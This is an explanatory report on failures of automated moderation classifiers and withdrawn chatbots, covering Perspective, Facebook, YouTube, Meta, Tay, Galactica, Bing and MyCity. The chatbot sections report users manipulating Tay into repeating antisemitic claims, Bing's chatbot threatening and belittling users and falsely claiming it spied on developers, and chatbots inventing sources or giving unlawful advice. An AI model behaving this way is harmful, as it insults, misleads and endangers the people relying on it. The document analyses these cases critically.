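As with Epic's sepsis alerts, moving the threshold reduces missed cases only by increasing false alarms, or the reverse. At the highest threshold, about 86% of the removed comments are hateful, but the site misses most of the hateful comments. At the lowest, it catches 90% of them, but only 13% of the comments it removes are hateful. Because only 1% of all comments are hateful, even a small false positive rate means many wrongful removals.

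### Perspective and the word "gay"

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released Perspective in 2017 as a free service that scored how "toxic" a comment was. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Perspective's documentation, reproduced in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), recommended using it to support human moderators and described it as "not intended for fully automated moderation".

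*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), by Jigsaw's own researchers, was the first detailed account of what had gone wrong. It described a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Early models trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

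The cause was the mix of comments in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, then almost 60% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Raters may have labelled all of these comments correctly, but the training data contained too few harmless uses of the word for the model to learn to distinguish them from toxic ones.

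An ordinary test did not reveal the model's errors on harmless comments containing "gay". The model had an AUC of 0.96 on 31,866 comments held back from training. Those comments came from the same Wikipedia pages as the training comments, so only about 160 of them would have contained "gay", far too few for errors on the harmless ones to change the AUC much.

Dixon and colleagues therefore built a test for this fault. They put 51 identity terms into template sentences such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", which produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. To correct the model, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments in length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model had learned that too. They gave another model 4,620 randomly chosen passages to check whether any improvement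 came simply from having more data.

The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed, at 0.959. The researchers measured bias by adding up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. This total fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, but rose slightly with the random passages. The fix reduced the bias, but most of the difference between identity terms remained.

The public service improved as well. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reported that in August 2017 Perspective gave "I am a woman" twice the toxicity score of "I am a man", and found the service much better three years later. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared the first version of the toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had built using the new method. The sixth version wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences containing words such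 as "gay" and "transgender", though some bias remained. Jigsaw thus had a measured reduction in bias about two years after launch, sooner than most corrections to risk scores.

As with COMPAS, a model can rank comments well within each group and still have this kind of bias. Suppose harmless comments containing "gay" all score 0.6 and toxic ones 0.9, while other harmless comments score 0.1 and other toxic ones 0.5. The model ranks comments perfectly within each group, so both AUCs are 1, but a site that removes everything above 0.55 would delete every harmless comment containing "gay" and keep all the toxic comments that do not contain it. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) cited AUCs of 0.96 to 1.0 across identity terms as a sign that Perspective was unbiased, but the first version of Perspective, which was clearly biased, also had fairly high AUCs within each group.

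The harm depended on what a site did with the score. As Dixon and colleagues pointed out, automatically removing high-scoring comments would make it harder to discuss gay people's lives. If moderators instead read every comment before publication and started with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" would appear sooner than other harmless comments.

### African American English

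Adding harmless examples corrects a skewed sample but not wrong labels, and researchers found wrong labels for African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) gave two examples of Perspective's toxicity scores. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, but "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same and is not an insult in the dialect, scored 95%.

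Their main experiment used classifiers they had trained themselves on two collections of labelled tweets that many other researchers relied on. These were the results for tweets that raters had not labelled offensive or abusive:

| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets | "Offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 99,996 tweets | "Abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

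These rates probably understate the problem, because if a rater had wrongly marked a friendly tweet as offensive, the test would count the classifier as correct when it repeated the mistake. The rates are for the researchers' classifiers, not Perspective, though Sap and colleagues reported similar racial bias in Perspective. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same pattern in five collections of tweets, so one careless group of raters is unlikely to explain it.

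To test whether the raters lacked context, Sap and colleagues had people judge 1,351 tweets. Raters given no information about the author thought that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. When the instructions named the dialect and asked raters to treat it as a clue to the author's race, the share fell to 33.1%. Three quarters of the raters were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, raters who see only the text lack information about the author that changes their judgments, and Perspective also scored text without that information.

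*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores for African American English agreed more with white raters than with Black ones. Much like raters with more racist beliefs, Perspective scored posts attacking Black people too low. Moderation based on its scores could therefore remove too many posts by Black users and too few posts attacking them. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) examined comments on which Perspective and human participants disagreed. Swearing appeared in 82% of the comments that Perspective scored much too high. Attacks on people's identity were the largest group among those it scored much too low, at 39%.

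### Later audits and the closure of Perspective

Perspective eventually covered 18 languages, and its errors differed between them. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A site using one threshold for every language would have moderated some languages more strictly than others.

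The scores were also easy to misread as probabilities. Jigsaw had calibrated them on a set of comments that was half toxic, a far larger share than most sites receive. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance that a comment in that set was toxic, the same score would mean only about a 30% chance among the Wikipedia comments, of which 9.6% were toxic.

Jigsaw retrained the model several times without letting users keep using an older version. Retraining may have improved the model, since slurs and coded language change, but researchers could no longer compare results from different years. When one team rescored a well-known set of test prompts, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number marked as toxic. A ranking of 37 language models by toxicity also changed.

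By then developers were using Perspective to clean training text for language models and to grade the models afterwards. A filter that removes too much African American English gives a model less of the dialect to learn from, and the same filter cannot detect the loss when developers use it to grade the model. In Perspective's favour, Hartmann and colleagues add that it did better on real posts than classifiers built by academics, and that its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about them. Competitors that published nothing may have had worse faults.

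Google will close the service on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool of this kind and the company's move to other problems. It does not mention bias. Jigsaw is not helping users switch to other services. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others can keep studying the model, and have asked Jigsaw to release old versions of the model and the instructions it gave raters.

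### How Facebook counted hate speech

Two very different figures for Facebook's success against hate speech were circulating in October 2021. The company reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software found over 97% before any user complained. CBS News' *Whistleblower* quoted an internal study from the same year, copied by Frances Haugen, which estimated that Facebook acted on "as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6% of content involving violence and incitement.

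Both can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts in a week and Facebook removes 400 of them, of which its software found 388 and users reported 12. The software found 97% of the removed posts, but Facebook removed only 4% of the hateful posts. The 9,600 posts left up do not affect the first figure, which would rise to 100% if Facebook ignored users' reports.

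Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied for the company in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). He accepted that the 97% figure did not measure what the software missed. He wanted people to judge Facebook by the prevalence of hate speech, which had fallen to 0.05% of views, and he credited better AI systems with much of the fall.

*Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020) explained that Facebook estimates prevalence by having reviewers label a sample of what users see. This can detect hate speech that the classifier missed, so it is a much better measure than the 97%. It also accounts for posts that Facebook leaves up but shows to fewer people. If the 9,600 remaining posts in the example get 1,000 views each, out of 19.2 billion total views, prevalence is 0.05%. If Facebook halves their reach, prevalence falls to 0.025%,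 even if it removes no more posts.

Rosen also defended the small number of removals, saying Facebook set a high threshold for automatic deletion because a lower one would also remove posts by people describing or condemning abuse they had suffered. The first table shows this trade-off, and Perspective's early errors support his concern. But some users can face frequent abuse even when overall prevalence is low, as Béjar's Instagram survey suggested, and the prevalence figure depends on reviewers understanding every language in the sample.

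Reports also differ on what the low estimate counted. CBS News presented it as a share of hate speech, while OODA Loop described it as the share of hate speech views that came from posts the systems removed. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* summarised other internal documents in which staff doubted the technology more generally. In one case, a classifier had confused cockfights with car crashes, and researchers spent weeks trying to work out why.

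### YouTube's switch to automation in 2020

When its reviewers went home in March 2020 because of the pandemic, YouTube in effect ran a large test of moderation with much less human checking. Normally its software flags videos and people decide whether to remove them, and reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. With fewer reviewers, the company could either remove less or let the software delete more videos without review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that it chose to remove more, knowing that some harmless videos would be removed too.

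These are the figures for the last mostly normal quarter and the first full quarter of automation:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The totals come from Tubefilter (2020) and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Software was the first to detect 95% of the videos removed in the second quarter, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Removals for suspected extremism and possible danger to children more than tripled because YouTube accepted lower accuracy in those two areas. The videos it removed in those areas included innocent dares and challenges.

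YouTube restored 161,000 videos after appeals, about four times as many as in the previous quarter. These were 1.4% of the 11.4 million videos removed. The share removed by mistake was at least that high, since owners appealed less than 3% of removals and some will not have known or cared that a video had gone. We cannot apply the 50% success rate of appeals to all removals, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. To find the error rate, YouTube would have had to ask reviewers to check a random sample of the removed videos.

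YouTube had expected the mistakes and tried to limit the harm. It assigned extra staff to appeals, and it mostly did not issue strikes, the penalties that can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. In September it began bringing back more human reviewers. Neal Mohan, then chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines could not be as precise as people. YouTube took about six months to correct the problem by restoring the old arrangement, which it could do only because it had not dismissed its reviewers.

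### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Facebook's moderation failed in a less foreseeable way during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. Palestinians complained that their posts were disappearing, while Jewish groups complained that antisemitic posts were staying up. The Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked for an independent inquiry. Meta commissioned one from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, which published its findings in September 2022.

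BSR found that Meta wrongly removed some posts and wrongly left others up in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and its systems detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. Hebrew posts that broke the rules were more likely to stay up.

Much of the difference came from how Meta had built and staffed the system. It had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the fighting. Its rules on dangerous organisations drew on US terrorism lists, which affected Arabic posts more. BSR also suspected that the Arabic classifier made more mistakes with the Palestinian dialect, and that some posts went to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. On peak days Meta had up to ten times as many cases as usual and too few reviewers in either language.

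A worker at an outsourcing company, not a classifier, made one of the worst mistakes by adding #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. The worker had copied terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. People were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had entered a few days earlier. Users reported the block on May 11, and Meta explained it the next day.

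Other errors had longer-lasting effects. A wrongful removal added a strike to the user's account, and strikes could make later posts harder to find. Unlike YouTube in 2020, Meta left these "false" strikes in place unless the user appealed successfully. A journalist who had a few posts wrongly removed in one week could therefore reach fewer people for the rest of the conflict.

The review could not calculate error rates that would settle the argument, because Meta had no figures on how much content from Israel and the Palestinian territories broke its rules. Nobody knew how many removals there should have been in either language. BSR found harm to Palestinians' freedom of expression, while *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* (Sissons, 2022) stressed that BSR had found no evidence of intentional bias. The two findings are compatible, since a company that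 builds a classifier for only one of the languages can treat speakers unequally without meaning to.

Of the 21 recommendations, Meta agreed to carry out ten in full and four in part, promised to study six and rejected one. By September 2022 it had launched a Hebrew classifier and put expert teams in charge of approving blocked keywords. It was still studying how to send Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect. News Sniffer's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*, an archived press report, describes documents showing that Meta measured the accuracy of its moderation in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Without that measurement, Meta could not know how well its Hebrew classifier worked.

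### The threshold after October 7, 2023

The next war tested these changes. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hostile comments in the region rose five- to tenfold, and Meta lowered its filters' threshold for action from 80% to 40%, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reports that hostile comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so managers tightened the filters again, but only there, and Muslim employees objected.

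If the Arabic classifier was still less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, this second step would have increased wrongful removals most for people writing in that dialect. But leaving the filters unchanged would also have harmed people, since some of the comments were threats and abuse.

The Oversight Board reviewed two videos that Meta's systems had removed. One showed a woman begging her kidnappers for her life on October 7, and the other appeared to show the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* reports that the Board accepted that the lower thresholds helped Meta catch more harmful posts but found that they had also led to these removals. Quartz reported that in one case a classifier score decided both the removal and the rejection of the owner's appeal, without human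 review. An appeal decided by the same classifier score cannot correct the classifier's mistake.

In October 2024, civil society groups wrote to Meta that it had not done enough about the 2022 recommendations (ARTICLE 19, *Israel and Palestine*, 2024). Meta published its final progress report in December 2025, more than four and a half years after the events that prompted the review (Meta, 2025).

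### Meta's reversal in 2025

For years Meta had tried to find more harmful content automatically, but on January 7, 2025 it announced that it would cut back on automated detection. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of the removals may have been mistakes.

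Meta kept automatic detection for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, it would wait until somebody reported a post. It also raised the confidence its systems needed before removing anything, relaxed its rules on hateful conduct and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Waiting for reports and requiring higher confidence moved Meta towards the top row of the threshold table, where there are fewer wrongful removals and more missed harm.

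In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that moderation mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the increase in violent and graphic content partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes and partly to users sharing more of it.

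A company can halve its mistakes without improving its judgement if it removes half as many posts and the same share of those removals are wrong. The prevalence figures leave out posts that the relaxed rules now allow, however much those posts upset the people they are about. So the figures support Meta's claim that it now deletes fewer harmless posts, but they probably miss some of the resulting harm to users.

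Hartmann and colleagues describe the decision as part of a wider retreat since 2024, in which platforms have cut moderation staff, loosened their rules and given researchers less access to data. Meanwhile, platforms are expected to assess harmful content under European and British laws, and doing so requires someone to measure it.

Users still lost whole accounts by mistake after Meta reduced automatic removals of posts. In the summer of 2025 the BBC reported on users whom Meta had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and banned. Meta restored several accounts after journalists asked about them. It acknowledged a technical error that had suspended some Facebook groups but said it knew of no general rise in wrongful account bans. Users blamed automated moderation, but Meta did not confirm this. Meta had kept automatic detection for child sexual exploitation, where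 there is good reason to set a low threshold. But a false accusation of this kind does far more damage than the loss of one post, so quick review by a person is more important.

### Language models as moderators

Platforms have begun to replace or supplement older classifiers with large language models. Kaplan wrote that Meta was using them to give a second opinion on some posts before taking action. A second model can prevent the first one's mistakes, unless both make the same mistake because they were trained on similar text or labels.

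Some of these models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take the moderation rule as part of their input. A company can describe what it wants to remove in ordinary language, whereas Perspective's developers had to collect thousands of new labels to change what it detected. The rule can also include instructions about context, such as leaving up a post that quotes a slur to condemn it. This could help with several of Perspective's faults, but only if the person writing the rule has thought of them.

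The same flexibility makes errors harder to track. A small change in a prompt's wording can alter decisions on many posts, and Hartmann and colleagues found that developers record versions of their prompts no more carefully than they used to record versions of their models. OpenAI's free moderation service offers thirteen fixed categories, and the company can replace the underlying model at any time without changing the service's name. Anyone who measures its error rate one month may be using a different model the next, as happened to Perspective's users.

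## Four chatbots withdrawn or restricted after launch

A chatbot writes its own replies to whatever users type, so no developer can check every possible answer in advance. Microsoft's Tay and Bing chatbots, Meta's Galactica and New York City's MyCity adviser all gave abusive, invented or legally wrong answers soon after release. Microsoft and Meta withdrew or restricted theirs within days, but New York City kept MyCity running for more than two years.

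### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. The company already had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users, and wanted to see whether the idea would work in a very different culture. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft said it had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience".

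Tests with that aim would mainly reveal how Tay might disappoint a friendly user. But some people on Twitter wanted to make Tay post terrible things. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Trust Tay's Trespasses*, Tay had a "repeat after me" function, so users could dictate a message. Tay also picked up claims from conversations. Soon after one user suggested that Jews were probably behind the September 11 attacks, Tay posted the claim as fact.

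Microsoft first deleted the worst tweets, then took Tay offline within 16 hours of its release. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That is about 100 tweets a minute, too many for staff to read before they appeared.

Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, said the company was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016). Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users and admitted a "critical oversight" in failing to prepare for it. Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016) objected that the danger of encouraging a chatbot to repeat people should have been obvious. A few testers told to make Tay say something racist would probably have found the weakness quickly. XiaoIce's success in China was poor evidence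 that Tay would be safe on Twitter.

Microsoft also said that it needed to test such systems with large groups, sometimes in public, to improve them. It probably learned from public use how fast hostile users could organise, which a small trial might have understated. But it could have discovered before release that people could dictate messages to Tay.

The company never repaired Tay. In December 2016 it released a more restricted successor, Zo, which avoided subjects such as politics and religion. This kind of restriction prevents many offensive replies, but it also blocks harmless conversations, such as one about a religious festival. Jigsaw's early classifier similarly scored harmless sentences containing the word "gay" as toxic.

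### Galactica, November 2022

Galactica was a language model for scientists. Language models learn by repeatedly guessing missing words in a text, as The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* explains. Meta trained Galactica on 48 million scientific articles and on specialised material such as citations, mathematics and code. On November 15, 2022, Meta opened a public demo that could summarise research and solve equations.

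The model had done well on standard tests. Meta's researchers reported that it completed 68.2% of a set of equations correctly, compared with 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3. On a hard mathematics test it scored 20.4%, compared with 8.8% for a much larger Google model. But these questions have short answers that a grader can check, and Meta was offering the model to the public for more ambitious work. On launch day Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that a user could type some text and get a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

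A model that gets each claim right 95% of the time would have an excellent test score. But if its errors are independent, a paper with 30 claims has only about a 21% chance of containing no mistakes.

Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported that scientists soon found Galactica crediting real researchers with papers that did not exist. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried the model and said its answers were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". The demo also filtered out entire categories of research, but a filter that blocks sensitive subjects cannot detect invented papers on harmless ones.

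Meta's team paused the demo on November 17, its third day, and kept the models available to researchers (*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022)). LeCun, annoyed, wrote in a post quoted by the blogger Hasnain, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it." Some users had set out to embarrass the model, but it also produced fake references when used as LeCun had advertised. A scientist who knew that a reference was fake was unlikely to be harmed by it, but a student might well have believed it.

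Meta did not bring the demo back, so withdrawing it quickly ended the public's exposure to the fault but did not fix it. Less than two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented sources, and kept it available. Calcalist's *Bird's eye view* reports that in April 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a user that the law professor Jonathan Turley had harassed students on a trip to Alaska, and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. The severity of the fault therefore cannot fully explain why Meta withdrew its product. People may have expected more accuracy from a tool for scientists than from a general chatbot.

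### Bing's chatbot, February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023. It used GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release under that name until March. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes much more testing than Tay had received. Starting in late summer 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI tried to make the model produce harmful replies. Other teams attacked the Bing product or looked for weaknesses in normal use. Microsoft also had a program play the user in simulated conversations, while GPT-4 checked the replies for harmful content. The document dates from April, so Microsoft may have improved some of these methods after the launch.

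Microsoft had also tested earlier versions on the public. It said it began testing a chat feature codenamed Sydney in India in late 2020, using older models. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* also reports a trial in Indonesia. On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed."

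Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, could not confirm that the exchange was genuine. Microsoft did not comment on it but said that lessons from the trials had helped it develop the new Bing. A researcher who found the complaint said the Microsoft representative who answered it seemed not to know what the user was talking about.

The new Bing chatbot told one of its first users, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other. It told a reporter from The Verge that it had spied on its developers through their webcams, according to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such replies. The chatbot presumably invented that claim, as Galactica had invented papers.

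After the first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of ratings for the AI-written answers were positive. It also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or reply in a tone the company had not intended. It said the likely causes were that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

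The way Bing prepared each reply helps explain why these problems grew. The software sent the model the user's latest message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's standing instructions and relevant search results. If the instructions are 500 words long and each exchange adds 200, the conversation is six times as long as the instructions after 15 exchanges. A test of one or two questions would end while the conversation was still shorter than the instructions. The conversation also includes the chatbot's own replies, so if it answers one rude message rudely, that answer becomes part of the text it responds to next.

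Microsoft wrote in a later post, *The new Bing and Edge*, that long and intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". But in its own data, about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, so a sample of 300 ordinary chats would have a 95% chance of including at least one that long. Most long chats were probably harmless, and Microsoft said a hostile reply took a lot of prompting. Still, Microsoft could have tested for this by having a few employees spend an afternoon in long, personal conversations with the chatbot.

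On February 17, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each session to five turns, where a turn is one question and one reply. After that, the user had to start again with an empty conversation. Its announcement of the cap, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. But many users wanted longer chats back, and the company relaxed the limit in steps:

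| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | No limit | No limit |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| About February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| March | 15 | 150 |
| March 25 | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

The later figures come from Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023). The final limit is twice the length at which the trouble first appeared, which suggests that Microsoft's changes to the model helped. Bing also now ended the conversation when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, which probably helped too. Microsoft's announcements did not compare the rate of hostile replies before and after the changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

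The cap did not prevent false statements in short chats. When a Washington Post reporter asked about the accusation against Turley, Bing repeated it and cited the article in which Turley had denied it.

### What Microsoft had carried over from Tay

Three days after Bing's launch, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said the company had learned from Tay to "get serious about responsible A.I. safety and ethics" (Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*). Microsoft had set up an ethics committee and an Office of Responsible AI since 2016, and had adopted a written standard for its products.

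Microsoft had people attack the Bing chatbot before its release, and it used classifiers to screen both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. It admitted users gradually from a waiting list and required them to log in. Bing answered one person at a time, so a hostile user could not make it broadcast propaganda as Tay had.

Microsoft's tests of the Bing chatbot concentrated on harms the company already knew how to define. Hanna Wallach, who led research on harmful content for Bing, said in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* that her team filled in templates with different groups and prejudices. One template asked how to convince a sister that dating a man of a certain ethnicity was sinful. This is a good way to measure whether a chatbot will endorse a prejudice, but testing whether it would insult its users or declare its love for them required someone to think of those possibilities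 first.

The complaint from India could have alerted them to the problem, but only if it reached people who could change the product. Scott told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab", and that may be partly true. If the complaint was genuine, however, a limited trial had already revealed the problem more than two months before the launch. The critic Gary Marcus emphasized this in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*

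Commercial pressure may also have made Microsoft less likely to apply what it learned from Tay. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that Microsoft had cut its Ethics and Society team from 30 people in 2020 to about seven, and that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted OpenAI's models in products quickly (Windows Central's *Backlash erupts as Microsoft cuts AI ethics staff*). Microsoft replied that it had made more people responsible for its AI principles elsewhere in the company. Other teams did the testing described above, so a larger ethics team might not have caught the problem.

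### MyCity, October 2023 to February 2026

New York City announced its chatbot for business owners in October 2023. It was part of MyCity, a new portal for city services, and ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. The city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages.

A chatbot that draws on official pages can still give wrong answers. Microsoft had warned in its April 2023 document on Bing that a model could add claims that were not in its sources. The city's only surviving evidence of testing before the launch appears to be a one-page summary from 2023. City auditors later found that the summary had too little detail to show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

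Five months after the announcement, The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*, an investigation published with THE CITY and Documented, described how the chatbot answered basic legal questions:

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Rule in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, with an exception for some small buildings |
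| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a 2020 city law |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not if the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |

The chatbot's answers could vary, and it correctly told one reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers. But when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. If the chatbot had been wrong only half the time, the chance of ten wrong answers would have been about one in a thousand. A single test of that question before launch would therefore probably have found the error.

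The Associated Press ran its own test of the chatbot the day before *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported on the dispute. The chatbot wrongly said that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also said that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten if it first assessed the damage and informed customers.

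Mayor Eric Adams accepted that some answers were wrong and promised to fix the problems, but he refused to take the chatbot down. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this approach "reckless and irresponsible". Weeks earlier, the city's commissioner for small businesses had told a panel that government could not risk losing people's trust "even one time", as The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported.

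Within days of the investigation, the city put a more prominent warning on the page against using the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked whether the chatbot could be used for professional business advice, the chatbot said yes. The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would accept, but in March 2025 it also added material from 311, the city's general information service.

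The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report* (2025) on MyCity found that the chatbot often failed to help in its second year, though it did not report new examples of illegal advice as blatant as those from 2024. The auditors tried questions whose answers had drawn bad press, along with new ones. When asked where a restaurant could leave its trash, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer to the same question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. In a city review, the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of the 48 questions it should have answered.

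The city's technology office defended the chatbot in a response that the New York City Comptroller published with the audit. The office said staff reviewed answers every week and that between 95% and 99% were accurate. The auditors objected that the office had left some questions out of its calculation. When they divided by all the questions users asked, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office's figure also excluded answers it had marked as having "room for improvement", though the auditors' method may be too harsh if it treats every unrecorded question as a failure.

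The two sides also disagreed about how satisfied users were. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of ratings were negative, while the office said negative feedback came to about 2.25% of all responses. The office's figure in effect counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure may exaggerate dissatisfaction, because annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating. Neither is a good measure of accuracy, since a landlord wrongly told that he can turn away tenants with vouchers might well give the answer a thumbs-up.

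New York City took the chatbot offline after a change of mayor. Zohran Mamdani took office on January 1, 2026, and on January 28 he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that ending it could save money. A member of his transition team had read the coverage by The Markup and THE CITY. By February 4 the chatbot was offline, with a notice that its "beta test has ended" (The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026)).

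Mamdani put the chatbot's cost at around half a million dollars, and building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. It is unclear how much the city spent running it. Mamdani acknowledged that the saving was tiny compared with a $12 billion budget gap. He was not giving up on AI, since his government had begun to embrace it by July, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

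### Why MyCity stayed up

New York reacted to bad publicity about as fast as the companies did. It changed the warning on its chatbot within four days of The Markup's investigation, but left the chatbot available while it was still giving false legal advice.

The errors also took longer to come to light than a racist tweet or an unwanted declaration of love, which anyone can recognise and many people will share. A false statement about housing vouchers looks like an ordinary answer, and someone who already knew the law would have had little reason to ask. It took reporters and housing experts to find the mistakes, and even then nobody could tell whether a business had acted on them. Tenants and workers were the most likely to suffer, and they might never learn that a landlord or employer had consulted the chatbot.

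Microsoft had linked Bing's hostile replies to long conversations, so it could cut those short while leaving most searches unaffected. MyCity's errors were harder to contain because they covered housing, employment and consumer law, and no single setting could remove them. The city would have had to check answers on each subject against the law, or block the subject until it had done so. Los Angeles avoided much of this problem by using chatbots with closely curated content and no large language model, its chief information officer told Offenhartz.

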